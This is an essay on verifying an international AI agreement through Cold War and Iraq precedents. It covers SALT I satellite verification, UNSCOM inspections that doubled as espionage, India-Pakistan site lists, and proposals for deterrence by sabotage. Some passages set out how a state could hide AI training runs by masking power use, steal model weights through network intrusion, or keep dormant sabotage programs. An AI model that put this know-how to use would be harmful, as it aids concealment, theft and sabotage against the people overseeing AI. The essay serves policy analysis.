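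In 2021 Vaynman could still point out that AI systems made strange mistakes with unfamiliar data. More capable systems would find more violations, but also draw more conclusions from whatever else the inspectors collected. Daley describes what this could mean for AI data centers. A series of reports on how many chips were in use, with no detail about the work, could show how often a laboratory ran experiments. Records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing power would be in a crisis. Combined with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements, these reports and records might reveal when the next model was due. The inspected state's rival can also store the data and analyze it again years later with a better system.

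Daley expects this fear to grow with each exchange. A state that worries about what its data will reveal shares less of it, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's skeptics then demand more access, which worries the state further. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Vaynman thinks treaties may keep relying on cameras and human observers, because governments already know how much a spy can learn from them.

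## SALT I and the agreement not to interfere with spy satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons without letting inspectors into either country. On May 26, 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defenses against those missiles and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each government would monitor the other's compliance from outside its territory, mostly with satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites.

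### What the two governments promised

Article V of the Interim Agreement and Article XII of the ABM Treaty contain the same three rules. Each side will use its own "national technical means of verification" to check compliance, in keeping with international law. Neither will interfere with the other's means when they are used in this way. Neither will use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", although neither has to change how it currently builds, assembles, converts or overhauls weapons.

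National technical means (NTM) are a state's own instruments for observing another from outside. They include satellites, which were the most important, and ground stations, ships and aircraft that monitor missile tests from beyond the border. Neither agreement mentions satellites or defines NTM, which was convenient because the United States did not publicly admit to flying spy satellites until 1978. But in a letter submitting the agreements to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) said that the promise of non-interference would, for example, prohibit interfering with an orbiting satellite used to verify the treaty.

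The clause's reference to international law also excluded from its protection spy planes that entered Soviet airspace without permission, because such flights were illegal.

The exemption for current practices meant that shipyards that already had roofs could keep them. The American delegation worried about this, and stated six days before the signing that it attached importance to applying Article V to the places where submarines were fitted out or berthed. Both sides could take such questions to a new Standing Consultative Commission. If one side's satellites detected something ambiguous, the other side could volunteer an explanation there, but it did not have to allow an inspection.

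### What satellites could and could not count

CORONA, the first successful American photographic satellite program, began returning film from orbit in August 1960. It searched large areas for new sites, and from 1963 a second type of satellite, GAMBIT, took detailed pictures of a few of them. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had built no new complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the past year, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified records. They reasoned that CORONA would have photographed any new complexes.

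The Interim Agreement used this ability well. It prohibited both sides from starting to build more land-based launchers after July 1, 1972, but did not state how many each side had. The Department of State put the American total at 1,054 and the Soviet total at about 1,618, including launchers under construction. The two governments did not have to agree on the exact Soviet total, because an analyst looking for a violation only had to spot a new silo. The agreement set numerical ceilings for missile submarines, 62 for the Soviet Union and 44 for the United States, but submarines are large and spend months in shipyards, where satellites can see them.

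Satellites could not show how many spare missiles were in storage or how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. Not knowing the number of warheads was a serious problem because both countries were developing missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. The agreement let the United States put the new Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, into existing silos. A field of 100 silos could go from 100 warheads to 300 without any new launchers.

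The agreement also left its limits on size unclear. The two sides agreed not to enlarge their silos by more than 10–15%, but did not say whether this applied to one dimension or to all of them. A silo 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more volume. They could not agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, so the United States announced its own. The agreement did not cover mobile launchers, which can move between photographs. The American delegation withdrew its proposal to ban them and declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

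A satellite could find a silo but could not establish what it was for. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the construction of special-purpose silos among alleged Soviet violations. The Soviet Union said these silos were launch control facilities.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, knew these limits better than the negotiators did. One of its officers wrote that the NRO's representative in the talks needed to "temper the optimism" about what the satellites could do. The NRO estimated that the most demanding version of SALT might require launching each of its two main types of photographic satellite six times a year instead of four, at an extra cost of $144 million. The extra launches would be needed partly because of a plan to photograph built-up areas twice every six months in case they hid mobile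 missile defenses.

### One agreement to cap weapons, another to keep both sides exposed

The freeze on launchers was an ordinary arms limit, and a country that violated it would gain extra weapons. The ABM Treaty limited defenses so that each country would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles. A country facing a missile defense has reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2017), and both governments wanted to avoid that arms race.

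The ABM Treaty allowed each side 100 interceptors around its capital and another 100 around one field of ICBMs. The United States had 1,054 missiles on land and 656 on submarines, 1,710 in all. If each of 200 Soviet interceptors had destroyed a missile, 1,510 would still have got through. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each, which would have raised the number getting through to 1,610. A few dozen secret interceptors would have made little difference, while a defense of the whole country, which would have mattered a great deal, would have needed large radars to track incoming warheads.

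The treaty therefore has detailed rules about radars. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be little use for guiding interceptors in the interior. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) attached to the treaty also restricted certain large radars if their average power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square meters exceeded three million. A radar with a 300-square-meter antenna would reach that limit at 10,000 watts. A photograph could show the area of the antenna but not the power, so analysts also needed satellites that intercepted radar signals.

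When American analysts found no forbidden radars, they learned that the Soviet Union was complying and that American missiles could still reach it. The same evidence served both limit verification and deterrence transparency because the two governments had agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. This is the best historical support for the idea that a treaty could keep AI projects open to attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty in support of an understanding against hardening those projects.

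One weakness of this comparison is that the ABM Treaty mainly kept cities exposed, whereas MAIM would keep the AI projects themselves exposed. Cities can be found without satellites, and the weapons that would retaliate were supposed to survive. The treaty let each side defend one of its missile fields, and the American delegation said that the next round of talks should reduce threats to both sides' retaliatory forces. The closest Cold War equivalent to MAIM would have been an agreement to keep missile silos easy to destroy, which would have rewarded whichever side attacked first.

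Officials at the time also had trouble telling whether a rival was protecting a valuable facility or preparing a missile defense. In 1970 the American delegation announced that it would regard any increase in the air defenses around the Soviet early-warning radars, known as Hen House, as inconsistent with an agreement. It reasoned that the radars could track warheads and so had "significant ABM potential". But the Soviet Union might have wanted to protect them simply because they were valuable. A government watching a rival tighten security at its data centers would face the same difficulty.

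### Why a similar proposal failed in 1964

Eight years before SALT I, the United States had proposed a broader freeze on long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses. Coe and Vaynman compare the two to test their theory. The freeze would have limited missiles, which a country can build and store indoors, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union refused. A 1963 paper for the US arms-control agency had already identified the main Soviet worry, that access to Soviet territory could reveal targets and make an American first strike against Soviet forces more effective.

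American officials did not really want the inspections either. They feared that inspectors checking a ban on new warhead vehicles would learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defenses. They decided that inspections of production facilities were against the American interest, but that they could not verify a freeze without more observation. The trade-off between transparency and security was too severe for a deal.

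By the time of SALT I, satellites could verify enough for the United States to drop its demand for inspections. They could reliably detect launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that governments reach agreements without inspectors when they can detect cheating well enough from outside.

Coe and Vaynman explain the choice of launchers convincingly, but the timing less completely. They attribute the change to the launch of American spy satellites, but CORONA had been working for more than three years by 1964. After that, the satellites' coverage and detail improved, as did analysts' confidence. The balance of forces also shifted. Coe and Vaynman mention that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons. By 1972 it had over 500 more land-based launchers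 than the United States, completed or under construction, so it had much less to lose from stopping. Better satellites may have been necessary for SALT I but not sufficient.

### Whether SALT made spying from orbit legitimate

Many people credit SALT I with making satellite reconnaissance legitimate. According to a paper in the CIA's declassified files, it was surprising that the Soviet Union had "sanctioned the right" of the United States to gather military information this way. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air, and Soviet officials had dismissed the idea as legalized espionage.

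The Soviet Union tolerated spy satellites for years before it agreed in SALT I not to interfere with them. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) describes how Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. At a summit in Paris that month, Khrushchev protested furiously about the plane but said that unmanned craft did not bother him. By 1962 both countries had photographic satellites and each knew about the other's. In 1963 the Soviet Union still tried to get the United Nations to ban spying from space, although Khrushchev was privately telling visitors that both sides did it. A State Department memo of January 1964 concluded that other countries had come to accept the practice in fact, if not in law.

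The 1967 Outer Space Treaty barred states from claiming sovereignty over space. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, this gave the United States a legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries, and states generally accepted verification, early warning and crisis management as peaceful uses of space.

SALT I therefore confirmed a well-established practice. It added a written promise not to interfere with spy satellites, a rule against new concealment and a forum for complaints. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want these terms. In informal discussions in late 1970, American negotiators noted that it wanted to protect its satellites.

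### How far the promise protected verification alone

A photograph that helps a verifier count silos also helps an attacker target them, but targeting needs more precision. If a missile typically misses its aiming point by m meters and the map is wrong by p meters, the combined error is about

√(m² + p²).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the missile's own error is 400 meters. If the map is wrong by a kilometer, the combined error is 1,077 meters. A satellite survey accurate to 100 meters reduces it to 412 meters. That difference could decide whether a hardened silo survives, but the number of silos is the same with either map.

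The promise formally covered only instruments that were checking compliance, but in practice it also protected the collection of targeting data, because the same camera did both jobs in the same pass. To justify blinding an American satellite, the Soviet Union would have had to argue that the satellite was not counting silos, and the United States could then have used the same argument against Soviet satellites.

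The United States had considered a way to separate the two uses. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed an open satellite system that would only verify arms-control agreements. The government could have shown the world pictures from this system when it accused the Soviet Union of cheating, without revealing what its secret satellites could do. The administration did not accept the proposal. An open system might have given the public better evidence of compliance, but it would not have made silos safer, because the secret satellites would have kept flying.

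The promise also restricted what the two sides did to satellites, but not the weapons they could build. The Soviet Union had been testing a weapon that could destroy satellites in orbit, and it resumed the tests in 1976, while the ABM Treaty was in force. In 1978 the director of the CIA, Stansfield Turner, said, "Russians can kill us in space" (Bateman 2020, *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons*). Such tests did not break the promise as long as nobody attacked a satellite that was verifying an agreement.

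The agreement not to interfere with spy satellites becomes harder to defend as armed forces use satellites more directly in fighting. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk*, from CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, notes that the superpowers understood the Outer Space Treaty to protect satellites used for warning and verification, but not those used for aggression. Armed forces now routinely use satellites to find targets and direct attacks, so a state at war would have a strong reason to attack them even if they also helped verify a treaty.

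### What would correspond to a spy satellite for AI

Satellites could play the same part in an AI agreement, with the same strengths and weaknesses. They would be most useful for verifying a freeze on building large data centers. As with the silos, analysts would only have to notice new construction, so the parties would not need to agree on how many chips each had. Satellites would be much less useful for verifying a cap on training runs. A survey every six months was adequate for silos, which take a year or more to build, but a 90-day training run could start and finish between two surveys.

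The SALT rule against concealment would need rewriting for AI limits, because data centers already have roofs and the exemption for current construction practices would let them all stay covered. A useful rule would have to cover what an observer can measure from outside. American officials discussed a similar rule for SALT, to stop the Soviet Union from altering the radio signals its missiles sent during tests. For AI, the parties could promise not to disguise cooling equipment or mask the rhythm in power use that Kimpson, Baker and Graham used to detect training in simulations. But some data-center operators already smooth their power use to avoid disturbing the grid. An exemption for current practices would protect them, and anyone hiding a training run could claim to be doing the same.

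#### Entering a rival's network

An intelligence service could learn far more by breaking into a developer's computers, where it might read the list of training jobs. A government could call this a national technical means, since it would use its own tools and need no permission. But hacking differs from satellite observation in several ways that matter to a treaty.

A satellite's camera cannot change what it photographs, but an intruder who can read training records with an administrator's password can usually also corrupt the run or delete the saved copies of the model. The owner who finds the intruder cannot know whether it meant to read the records or do damage. American officials faced a similar problem in 1969, when they considered a ban on tests that released several objects in space. The ban would have stopped tests of missiles with several warheads, but American spy satellites also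 released several capsules, to return their film. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO examined the time and place of release, weight, drag and propulsion, and found that none of them distinguished a film capsule from a warhead well enough to write a verifiable ban. The purpose of a program planted in a network is even harder to judge, because the intruder can replace it with another program later.

Even read-only access to a network can do harm, because a spy who copies a model's parameters has the model itself, whereas photographing a missile does not give a spy the missile. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy them in about 47 minutes. A state that promised to tolerate spying in its networks would therefore give its rival a chance to steal the work that the treaty was supposed to limit.

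The promise would also be difficult to keep. A government can leave a satellite alone by doing nothing, but to leave an intruder alone, a company would have to keep a known security hole open, because an ordinary repair would violate the treaty. Criminals or a third country could use the same hole.

Network spying also has a weaker legal basis than satellite spying. The Outer Space Treaty supported the use of satellites, while a network intrusion reaches into another state's territory, as the U-2 did, and governments disagree about when such an intrusion is unlawful. Sislin and Caddell point out that the United States struggles with norms on state-sponsored intrusions partly because there is no clear international law and often no effective way to trace them. Satellite spying became acceptable when both superpowers decided they had more to gain than lose from it. The same could happen with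 network spying, but the risk of sabotage and theft makes the bargain much worse.

#### Where a line could run

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a promise not to interfere with the parties' satellites. Suppose that under such a treaty, China found and deleted an American program that was recording the training jobs at one of its data centers. The treaty would allow this if the promise covered only satellites and other instruments that observe from outside. But if the promise covered every means of gathering intelligence, China would have broken the treaty, even though the program might have been able to wreck the site.

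The narrower promise is more workable. It would protect observation from outside and treat network spying as most espionage has always been treated, with neither side permitting it and each free to stop what it finds. A treaty could also ban tampering with computers that comply with the limits. Such a ban would be hard to verify, since a government could keep a dormant program in place and use it only in a crisis. The draft would give governments a reason to keep such programs, because it allows sabotage as a last resort.

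A sensor installed by agreement could give a rival some of the information it would otherwise seek by intrusion. If the sensor's connection physically carried data in only one direction, the rival could read power use or the number of active chips but could not send commands back. The sensor would need the owner's consent, which makes it closer to an inspection than to a satellite, and both sides would have to agree on what it reported.

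This line would not satisfy a government that relied on sabotage. Its satellites could look for new underground construction, much as analysts once watched for forbidden radars, but they could not show whether a company had changed its passwords or fixed a security flaw. The government would have to break into a rival's network to confirm that it was still open to attack.

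## The inspections of Iraq and their use for intelligence and targeting

A government that lets in foreign monitors may also let in foreign spies, as Iraq did in the 1990s. The United Nations Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, in April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Under the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometers, and economic sanctions would continue until it did. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with Iraq's nuclear program, with UNSCOM's help. No international agency had ever tried to disarm a country against its will, according to the Frontline television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999).

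### What UNSCOM could inspect and what it found

Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of all its banned weapons. UNSCOM would then check the declaration, supervise the destruction of the weapons and monitor factories and laboratories that could make new ones. The Arms Control Association explains that the burden of proof was on Iraq. The Security Council would decide about sanctions after hearing from the inspectors. According to the United Nations, inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice, copy any record, take photographs from the air and install their own equipment.

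Iraq's first declaration was false. It listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied that Iraq had a biological weapons program, according to the United Nations chronology *UNSCOM*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) estimates that Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back another 85, along with all its biological weapons. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had kept some banned weapons but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer, so inspectors had to verify the destruction of weapons they had never seen.

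The inspectors still found a great deal. In 1991 a team led by David Kay, an American, climbed a water tower at a military base and saw trucks leaving by the back gate. The team chased the trucks and photographed the uranium-enrichment equipment they were carrying, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had sent more than 250 inspection missions. It supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Iraq's main biological weapons plant, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM Main Achievements*.

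UNSCOM depended on governments for most of this work. It spent $25–30 million a year, while governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much. The CIA provided a U-2 spy plane. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM in 1991, told Frontline that the UN had nobody who could interpret the plane's photographs. UNSCOM recruited people from national intelligence services to do it.

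### From borrowed photographs to intercepted radio

UNSCOM began to act more like an intelligence agency after a failed inspection in July 1992. It had a tip that Iraq was keeping an archive of weapons documents in the agriculture ministry, but Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors in. The inspectors waited outside for days while crowds threw vegetables at their cars, and they left after someone tried to stab one of them through a car window. The Security Council did nothing. When inspectors entered the building weeks later, the archive was gone. Ritter calls this a watershed in Frontline's interview *What UNSCOM Achieved*. UNSCOM could no longer count on the Council to enforce access, so it needed to know what Iraq was moving and where.

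Ritter wanted more help with the U-2 photographs than the CIA would give, so in 1995 UNSCOM began taking them to Israel, with American permission. Israeli analysts might know who worked in a building or what had been delivered there. In return, Israel got to see American pictures of Iraq.

CIA officers also joined the inspections. Ritter describes working closely with a team from the agency's covert-action branch who could plan both inspections and coups. He says UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, knew who they were. Kay told Frontline that working with intelligence agencies was always "a bargain with the devil", because they would eventually use their access for their own missions. Ekeus told Lynch (1999), for the Boston Globe report *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that UNSCOM made inspectors promise in writing not to give their findings to their governments.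 But a senior American official told reporters that the Americans on the teams were "of course" debriefed afterwards.

In 1996 inspectors started recording Iraqi radio traffic. Under a plan called "Shake the Tree", a surprise inspection would provoke Iraqi units into moving hidden material, the U-2 would photograph the movement, and inspectors would record the orders. They most wanted to hear the Special Security Organization (SSO), which hid Iraq's weapons and also guarded its president, Saddam Hussein. It used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Ritter told Lynch that the team threw away anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety. But the recordings went to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding, and those governments had not promised to do the same.

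The eavesdropping took three forms:

| | Scanners carried by inspectors | Automatic receivers | Antennas hidden in camera relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1996 | March 1998 | 1996 |
| What they picked up | Radio traffic of Saddam's security units | The same | Messages between Iraqi commanders and their forces in the field |
| Who controlled the results | UNSCOM, with three governments decoding | The United States | The United States |
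| Whether UNSCOM's chairman knew | Yes | Yes, according to American officials | No |
| Evidence | American officials confirmed it | American officials confirmed it | Unnamed officials and documents |

The scanners and receivers are the best documented. American officials described both to The Washington Post for an article of January 8, 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. They said the United States took over in March 1998 because inspectors would have been in danger if Iraqis had caught them with the scanners. Ritter says the United States pushed Britain and Israel out to control the information. After the takeover, the US National Security Agency decoded the messages and gave UNSCOM partial transcripts that only the chairman and his American deputy could see. Officials said they passed on everything relevant to banned weapons, but UNSCOM had no way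 to check.

The hidden antennas went further because they had nothing to do with disarmament. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors originally drove out to collect the tapes, which also logged each site's electricity use. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to the Washington Post report *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in them and placed some of the stations near important Iraqi military communications links. One inspector said that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of Iraq's V Corps.

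Gellman's sources said American officials had weighed the risk of discrediting arms control and accepted it, because they thought discovery was unlikely and wanted a source of information that would survive if UNSCOM changed or closed. An AI treaty could face the same problem with sensors in data centers. One-way data connections would not solve it, because a hidden antenna only needs to receive signals.

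### The disclosures of 1999

Ritter resigned in August 1998 and told the US Senate that the Security Council and the United States were failing to support the inspections. He later added that the United States had taken over UNSCOM's intelligence work for its own ends. On January 6, 1999, Lynch reported the eavesdropping in the Globe, and the Post, citing confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that he had "convincing evidence" of it (Gellman, in *UNSCOM colluded with US*). Annan's spokesman replied the same day that "we have only rumours" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999).

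Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, denied that UNSCOM had helped anyone to spy, saying "Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). He also denied handing the listening operation to the Americans, which is hard to reconcile with what American officials told the Post two days later. They confirmed the operation but called any information about Saddam's security a bonus, and said it had been of little use against the regime.

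In late February a State Department spokesman was still dismissing talk of espionage inside UNSCOM as propaganda for Saddam. After Gellman reported on the antennas in March, officials would not repeat their denials, but they did not confirm the story. Ekeus at first doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. By April he was calling the operation "a fatal lack of judgment" by whoever had ordered it. Butler said it would have been wrong if it had happened.

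Some of Ritter's claims have much weaker support. *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999) describes Ritter's account of a coup attempt against Saddam in June 1996, while an inspection team was in the country. Ritter says the team included nine CIA officers who might have organized the coup, but CBS News noted that he does not prove all his claims. He also had a grievance, because the FBI was investigating whether he had passed secrets to Israel. Kay and Butler thought his disclosures had damaged UNSCOM, and Kay blamed Iraq's behavior for UNSCOM's troubles. Ritter thought Butler had trusted Washington too much.

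### Operation Desert Fox

In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. UNSCOM withdrew its staff, and from December 16 to 19 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq without the Security Council's approval. The campaign, Operation Desert Fox, had nearly 100 targets, including air defenses, command posts, airfields, Republican Guard units, weapons plants and the forces that protected Iraq's weapons programs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *1998 – Operation Desert Fox*.

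Few of the targets seem to have been weapons sites. The CIA's *Iraq* (1999), a declassified assessment, found damage at 16 sites related to weapons of mass destruction, or about one in six of the targets if the two lists count sites in the same way. The Arms Control Association noted that suspected chemical and biological plants were missing from the Pentagon's list. One reason was that bombing them could have released deadly gases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Strikes Focus on Clear and Present Danger*.

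The bombs hit many of the organizations UNSCOM had been watching. Lynch lists the SSO, the headquarters of the Republican Guard and of Iraqi intelligence, and the home of the man who ran Saddam's security and the concealment of weapons. Ritter believes the Americans used his team's findings to choose targets. His best example is a barracks in Tikrit, where bombs hit the places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. Ritter says only his inspectors had known about the site.

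Butler strongly doubted this, because the Pentagon had many other sources and would not have relied on one for something so serious. The overlap in targets doesn't settle the question, since the SSO was an obvious target both for punishing Iraq for hiding weapons and for weakening Saddam. The Tikrit example is more specific, but Ritter could not have known everything American intelligence had. Iraqi officials couldn't know where the Americans got their information either, and they had good reason to suspect that the next team of inspectors would be gathering information for targeting.

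The bombing also ended the inspections. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, the cameras stopped working, and no UN weapons inspectors searched for banned chemical, biological or missile programs for almost four years. The bombing may have hurt American plans against Saddam too. William Arkin, an analyst of the Iraqi military, told Lynch that a coup would now be harder because Iraq had tightened its security.

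### What obstruction could prove

Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. It had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. In a 2018 study, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz argued that Iraq had kept blocking inspectors because Saddam was protecting himself. Coe and Vaynman use Koblentz's evidence to illustrate their trade-off between transparency and security. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites such as presidential palaces and offices of the Special Security Organization (SSO).

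These places were also where inspectors most needed to look. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and the SSO was in charge of hiding it. But an inspector who toured a palace would also learn how Saddam's guards protected him, at a time when the CIA was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as proof that it had weapons to hide, even though some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be refusing in order to protect Saddam.

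How much a refusal proves depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse:

odds of hidden weapons after a refusal = odds before × (chance that a guilty state refuses ÷ chance that an innocent state refuses).

As an invented example, suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding weapons, and that a state hiding weapons would refuse inspection 90% of the time. If a state without hidden weapons would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of hidden weapons to 90%. But if such a state would refuse 75% of the time because it feared a coup, the probability rises only to about 55%.

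American officials also had good reasons for suspicion before Iraq turned any inspectors away from its palaces. The Arms Control Association notes that Iraq had denied having a biological weapons program for four years. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and revealed how much Iraq had hidden. Later that year divers working for UNSCOM pulled dozens of missile gyroscopes out of the Tigris. An official who knew this might have started at 80% instead of 50%. If a frightened but innocent state would refuse 75% of the time, a refusal would raise the figure only to 83%. Iraq's record justified most of the suspicion, and its obstruction of palace visits should have added little.

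Even a successful inspection could produce ambiguous evidence. In September 1997 an inspector at a food laboratory seized briefcases from two SSO men and found papers about "biological activity" and the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens*. Iraq had once made a weapon from this bacterium, and Ritter took the papers as evidence of a secret program. But the bacterium is also a common cause of food poisoning, and the SSO, which guarded Iraq's president, had reason to test his food.

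Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections, the United States would have been satisfied, and there would have been no war. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted the inspections, but the rest of the argument assumes that Washington would have rewarded Iraq for disarming. According to Ritter, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright indicated in 1997 that sanctions would stay while Saddam was in power. If so, Iraq had little to gain from proving that it had disarmed, even if inspectors had kept every secret they learned.

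The UN tried to deal with Iraq's fears in February 1998. According to the United Nations, Annan negotiated special rules for entering the palaces, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. These measures did nothing about the interception of Iraqi radio traffic, which the United States took control of the following month.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and often kept paying their salaries. Resolution 1284 made UNMOVIC's staff UN employees, so the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government. UNMOVIC's head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return.

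These rules ended the open exchange of information that had drawn UNSCOM into other countries' operations. They also gave governments such as Israel, which had gained from working with UNSCOM, less reason to help. The rules could not keep out inspectors who lied about being spies. When inspectors returned to Baghdad in November 2002, Blix admitted that some might be spies and said he would order any intelligence agents off the team, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. UNMOVIC still used American U-2 flights, though it could also buy commercial satellite pictures.

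Iraq gave UNMOVIC better access than it had given UNSCOM and let inspectors into a palace without notice. The new staffing rules may have helped, but the American troops gathering nearby also gave Iraq an obvious reason to cooperate. The inspectors had less than four months before the invasion, too little time to show whether greater independence would have changed how the US government interpreted their findings.

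### How far the case applies to equals

After the disclosures, a State Department spokesman told Gellman that Iraq was "a unique case" and not a precedent, because other countries accept inspections voluntarily. Iraq did differ from those countries, since it had lost a war and could not inspect American bases in return. The United States, which supplied much of UNSCOM's equipment, also wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and could bomb Iraq with little fear of retaliation.

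The United States and China would negotiate an AI treaty as nuclear powers. If one misused its inspections, the other could expel the inspectors or misuse its own inspections in return. Most data centers also play no part in protecting a head of state. The closest parallel to an SSO office would be a site that trained AI models in one hall and decoded foreign communications in another. Its owner might obey every limit and still keep inspectors out of both halls, and a rival would have trouble telling whether the owner was cheating.

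Two equal powers could also insist on better protection against hidden equipment. Iraq had to accept relay stations that American technicians built and maintained. Equal powers could design their sensors together, build several identical ones and let the host take some apart before installing the rest. Even this might not be enough, since Iraqi technicians often opened the relay stations and, if Gellman's sources were right, never found the hidden antennas.

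## Declared sites under a promise of no attack, and declared sites that were attacked

Iraq had to admit inspectors without any promise that the sites they visited would not be attacked. Such a promise can change how risky it is for a state to declare its sites. India and Pakistan tell each other where their nuclear sites are and promise not to attack them. Iran declared its sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Israel and the United States bombed several of them. Under MAIM, states would treat declared AI sites more as Israel and the United States treated Iran's sites than as India and Pakistan treat each other's.

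### India and Pakistan's annual lists

The agreement between India and Pakistan grew out of Pakistani fears of an Indian attack. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might do the same to Pakistani enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes how Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their foreign secretaries signed a written version on December 31, 1988.

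The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), has three short articles. The first forbids each side to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other country. Installations include reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores with significant quantities of radioactive material. The second requires each side to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every January 1 and whenever there is a change. The third deals with ratification. The agreement puts no limit on what the sites may produce, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It also has no inspections, and India resisted a clause on regular contacts because it feared that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce them.

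India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on January 1, 2026, less than eight months after they had fought for four days. It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), and Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) confirmed that each side had handed over its list.

The lists may be incomplete. Within days of the first exchange, in 1992, a news report quoted anonymous Pakistani sources who said that India had left out important sites. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each side has questioned the other's list and that the agreement has no compliance measures. The lists' scope is also unclear. NTI describes them as covering civilian facilities, while Mehmood thinks they cover military ones too.

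Mehmood argues that an incomplete list does not break the agreement, because each side may choose which sites to include. This is a generous reading, since the agreement requires each party to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" and mentions no exceptions. The ban on attacks covers any nuclear installation, listed or not. A state that omits a site therefore keeps the site's legal protection and loses only the practical benefit of telling the other side's pilots to avoid it.

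The lists are also vague about location. Only those from 1999 are public, and they give degrees and minutes but not seconds. Mehmood estimates that this and other deliberate imprecision place a site somewhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometers. The larger circle covers

π × 6² ≈ 113 square kilometers,

about three-quarters of the area of Washington, DC. For some sensitive sites, the two governments give only the coordinates of a nearby town.

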